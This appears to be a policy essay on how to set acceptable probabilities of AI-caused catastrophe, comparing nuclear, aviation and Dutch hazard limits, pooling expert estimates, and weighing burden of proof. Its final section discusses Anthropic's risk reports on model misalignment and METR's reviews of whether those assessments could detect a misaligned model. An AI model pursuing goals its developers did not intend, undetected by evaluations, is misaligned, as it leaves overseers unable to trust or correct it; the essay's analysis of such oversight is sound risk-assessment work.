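In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell derives a limit from nuclear power. He argues that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a meltdown per year, an acceptable chance of extinction is between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The article also reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent, and that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put it at 25 percent.

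Russell's limit is presumably per year, while the estimates cover longer periods. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.1 percent per year, which is 100,000 times his higher limit of one in 100 million and a million times his lower one. Russell's ratio looks too small only if the full 10 percent is compared with the higher limit, which gives a ratio of ten million.

Russell starts from a stricter limit than nuclear practice has followed. The Reactor Safety Study's central estimate was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, 500 times the rate Russell treats as acceptable, and American regulators let those reactors run.

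A regulator could also extend the Dutch limits for hazardous plants to human extinction, but the allowed probability would depend enormously on the method. An event that kills everybody adds its full probability to each person's individual risk, so the individual limit would allow at most one in a million per year. The societal limit, 10⁻³/N², would allow about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year for eight billion deaths. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers eventually express their tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, which would remove the extra weight that the societal limit gives to large accidents. The Dutch rules allow ten deaths once in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁴ expected deaths per year. Keeping that product the same for eight billion deaths would allow a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per year.

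These limits differ by up to 17 orders of magnitude, and no feasible evidence could show that a technology met the two lower ones. Existing rules do not determine a limit for extinction, so somebody has to choose one. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration chooses the limits, not the manufacturers. Russell has asked governments to do the same for AI and, as NDTV reports, to set acceptable levels "for each type of consequence".

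For now, most of the choice lies with the companies. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* found in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance of this kind. xAI's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), concerns requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage. It gives the size of the harm but no probability, so "non-trivial" could mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another.

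*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes a risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will withstand, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. AI companies' thresholds usually describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a weapon. A company can apply such a threshold without estimating any probability, but it then needs a separate argument that the remaining risk is tolerable.

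The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has a similar gap, because it sets no maximum probability and lets companies define their criteria for accepting large-scale risks in terms of a model's capabilities. Companies that sign it must define and justify those criteria, and must not go ahead with a model that fails them. The code also requires a safety margin for errors in the assessment, and mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments as something to consider. A company that took past accuracy seriously would have to find out how often such assessments had been wrong, which hardly anyone has measured for AI.

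### Years, systems and conditions

A limit of one in a million per year allows a total risk over 75 years, roughly the time until 2100, of

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁷⁵ ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻⁵

or 7.5 in 100,000. Somebody who compared an estimate for 2100 directly with the yearly figure would make the risk look 75 times worse than it is. In the other direction, a limit of 1 percent by 2100 allows about 134 in a million per year, and a limit of 10 percent allows about 1,400 in a million. A limit of one in a million by 2100 allows only about 1.3 in 100 million per year, close to the higher of Russell's two figures.

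These conversions assume the risk is the same every year. If a total risk of 7.5 in 100,000 fell entirely within the decade when companies first built systems more capable than people, the yearly risk in that decade would be 7.5 times the limit. A regulator who looked only at the total would miss this.

Some estimates can't be converted to an average yearly risk because they have no end date. Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers for the probability that AI would ever cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and others for the probability that it would do so within the next 100 years. Only the answers to the second question can be converted.

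An estimate may also assume that somebody builds advanced AI. Max Tegmark, who helped find the flaw in the accelerator safety argument, has calculated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). Whether a regulator should compare a conditional figure like this with a limit depends on the decision. Suppose an expert gives advanced AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and catastrophe a 5 percent chance if it does. Her total is 0.5 percent, under a limit of 1 percent. But a company that asks for permission to build advanced AI is proposing to bring it about, so the regulator should use the 5 percent, which is over the limit. The total is more useful to a government deciding how much to spend on preparing for a disaster.

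Finally, a limit can apply to each system or to all of them together. Aviation's limit of one in a billion applies to each flight hour. If AI companies released a hundred systems a year for 75 years, and each had a one in a million chance of causing extinction, the total risk would be about 0.75 percent.

### Which figure to compare

Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 policy on safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' existing risk of sudden accidental death. The Commission compares the mean of the analysts' distribution with this goal, reasoning that cost-benefit analyses customarily use means and that the mean is the right figure for comparing death rates.

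Suppose an analyst is 90 percent confident that an accident happens once in a million years, but gives a 10 percent chance to once in 10,000 years. The median annual frequency is one in a million, and the mean is about 11 in a million. The expected number of deaths per year is the mean, not the median, multiplied by the number of people each accident would kill. A regulator who used the median would ignore the worse possibility.

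Aldama-Bustos and Douglas explain that earthquake engineers may design for either the mean or the 84th percentile of the hazard, which is one standard deviation above the middle of a bell curve. With a log-normal distribution, the 84th percentile is more cautious than the mean only while the range is fairly narrow. When analysts are very uncertain, it becomes the more lenient choice. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the 84th percentile is about 4.1 times the median and the mean is 2.7 times. If the 95th percentile is a hundred times the median, the 84th is about 16 times the median and the mean is 50 times.

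A percentile rule also suits a tank's failure frequency better than the probability of a one-off event. For AI catastrophe, a regulator would usually take a percentile of different people's estimates, so the result would depend on how many people of each opinion took part.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that when Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely extinction or disempowerment was, without specifying a date, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. If the limit on the same undated risk were 10 percent, the mean would exceed it but the median would not.

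A more cautious regulator could permit a technology only if every credible estimate is below the limit, so the decision would depend on the estimate of the most worried credible expert. A regulator more concerned about needless restrictions could act only if every credible estimate is above the limit, and the decision would then depend on the estimate of the most sceptical credible expert.

### Five estimates and three limits

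The five people in the earlier pooling example gave estimates of 0.01, 0.4, 3, 25 and 95 percent. If their end date is 2100, the rules give these verdicts:

| Figure compared with the limit | Value | Limit of 1 in a million | Limit of 1% | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 0.01% | Above | Below | Below |
| Median | 3% | Above | Above | Below |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.7% | Above | Above | Below |
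| Mean (linear pool) | 24.7% | Above | Above | Above |
| 80th percentile (fourth of the five) | 25% | Above | Above | Above |
| Highest estimate | 95% | Above | Above | Above |

If the limit is one in a million, even the most sceptical person's estimate is a hundred times the limit, so the disagreement doesn't change the decision. The same was true of the ammonia plant, where every team's societal-risk figures exceeded the Dutch limit. With a limit of 1 percent, only a regulator who waits for every estimate to exceed it would let AI pass. With a limit of 10 percent, half the rules would let AI pass.

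Widening the ranges changes some of these verdicts. Suppose the five figures are medians, and each person's 90 percent range runs from one hundredth of the median odds to 100 times the median odds. Their means are then about 0.3, 4.9, 15, 37 and 81 percent. The person who said 0.4 percent now has a mean above the 1 percent limit, although her median is unchanged. The median of the group rises to 15 percent and the logarithmic pool to 13 percent, so both cross the 10 percent limit. The linear pool rises only to 28 percent, which changes none of its verdicts. Asking these forecasters for wider ranges would therefore do little for a regulator who already uses the linear pool, but it could reverse the decision of one who uses the median.

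Real groups include people more sceptical than anyone in this example. Some XPT participants put extinction by 2100 below one in a million or at exactly zero, so not every estimate exceeds even the lowest limit in the table. If a regulator needed every estimate to be above the limit before restricting AI, a single estimate of zero would block any restriction, and if it needed every estimate to be below the limit before approving AI, somebody like Yampolskiy would block any approval. Under either rule, whoever decides which experts are credible would effectively decide the outcome.

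Even if the regulator ignored the top and bottom 5 percent of answers, the XPT's range would still run from about one in a million to 37 percent. Limits of 1 and 10 percent both lie well inside it. Someone who objects to comparing single estimates with limits would see such a range as a reason to report no verdict, much as a limit between belief and plausibility leaves the question open.

The regulator still has to act, and could use Britain's three risk zones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the nuclear version of these zones among existing criteria for acceptable risk. A regulator can require AI companies to reduce a risk in the middle zone as far as is reasonably practicable, without knowing exactly where in that zone it lies. But if the upper line for AI were 10 percent by 2100, the median of the five estimates would fall in the middle zone and the mean would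 fall above the line, so the regulator would still need a rule for deciding whether to stop development.

### Burden of proof and the cost of error

When the credible estimates lie on both sides of a limit, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing the passenger, two close relatives and the driver. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström then considers Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives a similar example, in which Boeing's head of safety announces a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe.

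Both comparisons put the burden on whoever creates the danger, because other people would be exposed to it without having agreed. For the same reason, the Dutch model for individual risk sets a stricter limit for people who neither chose a danger nor benefit from it.

But the taxi example is persuasive partly because a five-minute delay matters so little. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack, and the delay would raise the chance of death by 5 percentage points. The jump puts four lives at a 1 percent risk, or 0.04 expected deaths, while waiting adds 0.05. If both figures are right and nothing else matters, the driver should jump. AI could also save lives, so refusing it could lead to deaths too.

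Suppose that advanced AI would save five million lives a year through better medicine, and that delaying it by ten years would make it safer. The delay would lead to 50 million deaths that AI could have prevented. For the eight billion people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Lowering the risk from 2 to 1 percent would save 80 million lives in expectation, which justifies the delay. Lowering it from 0.1 percent to one in a million would save only about 8 million, which doesn't justify the delay, but a limit of one in a million would still require it. A strict limit can therefore lead to more deaths than it prevents if only people alive today count. Someone who also values future generations would accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living.

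In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. In their model, a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to make extinction less likely, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if the risk could not be reduced to zero. The result reverses only if greater wealth can keep raising people's well-being without limit.

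A simpler calculation shows why that assumption matters. If abundance multiplies the value of human life by B and extinction reduces it to zero, the gamble has a positive expected gain when the risk is below 1 − 1/B. For a 5 percent improvement, the highest acceptable risk is about 4.8 percent, and for a doubling it is 50 percent. People who expect AI to transform life for the better can therefore accept much higher risks than people who expect it to make a rich society slightly richer. Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so they think the total risk is even greater than the one they analyse.

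A government can also correct the mistake of delaying safe AI, but not the mistake of allowing AI that causes extinction. The delay loses years of benefits, but the government can lift the restriction when better evidence arrives. This difference favours putting more of the burden on developers, especially when a short delay would produce much better evidence. The argument is weaker if a restriction would mainly hold back careful developers, because less careful ones might then build the dangerous system first.

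Companies can also take on the burden themselves and later drop it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes how Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, accused the company of abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A lack of good evidence would have been a reason to stop under the old commitment, but the company may now continue while it looks for more.

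### A verdict on the evidence

Anthropic publishes assessments of whether its own models could cause a catastrophe, including through misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The headings of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) state the main claims in words: severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, unnoticed by Anthropic, is "very unlikely", and if it exists, the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.

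Such words are hard to compare with a limit. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 5 percent and "somewhat likely" to mean 60 percent gets at most a 2 percent chance of catastrophe by this route (0.05 × 0.4). A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 0.5 percent instead gets at most 0.2 percent. A limit of 1 percent lies between these two figures. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's overall rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, but the words alone don't show whether the risk doubled or increased a hundredfold.

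METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

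The reviewers' best guess concerns the size of the risk and their criticism concerns the evidence, so the two are compatible. Suppose that before seeing a company's assessment, a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its models are dangerous. The assessment gives a reassuring result for 95 percent of safe models, but also for 70 percent of dangerous ones. A reassuring result should therefore lower the reader's estimate only to 7.6 percent. If the assessment gave that result for just 1 percent of dangerous models, the estimate should fall to about 0.1 percent. The best guess is "safe" in both cases, but only the second assessment provides much evidence for it.

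A regulator should also respond differently to a verdict that the risk is too high than to a verdict that the evidence is too weak. If the estimated risk is too high, the developer has to make the system safer or stop. If the evidence is too weak, better tests or more access for outsiders might be enough, and the burden of proof determines whether the developer may continue in the meantime. Weak evidence can also raise the estimate. If the reader puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent from dangerous models and 0.01 percent from safe ones, the first assessment leaves a mean risk of about 0.8 percent and the second about 0.02 percent. Only the first exceeds a limit of 0.1 percent, although both assessments gave the same reassuring result.

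Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither. Since the reviewers agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, their agreement gives little reassurance about more capable models.

METR had much more access when it examined a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can keep it safe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to give warning while the risk is still low, so a company can cross it without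 exceeding a tolerance limit.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions but reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Outsiders therefore can't check for themselves how well the evidence supports METR's conclusions about the risk.
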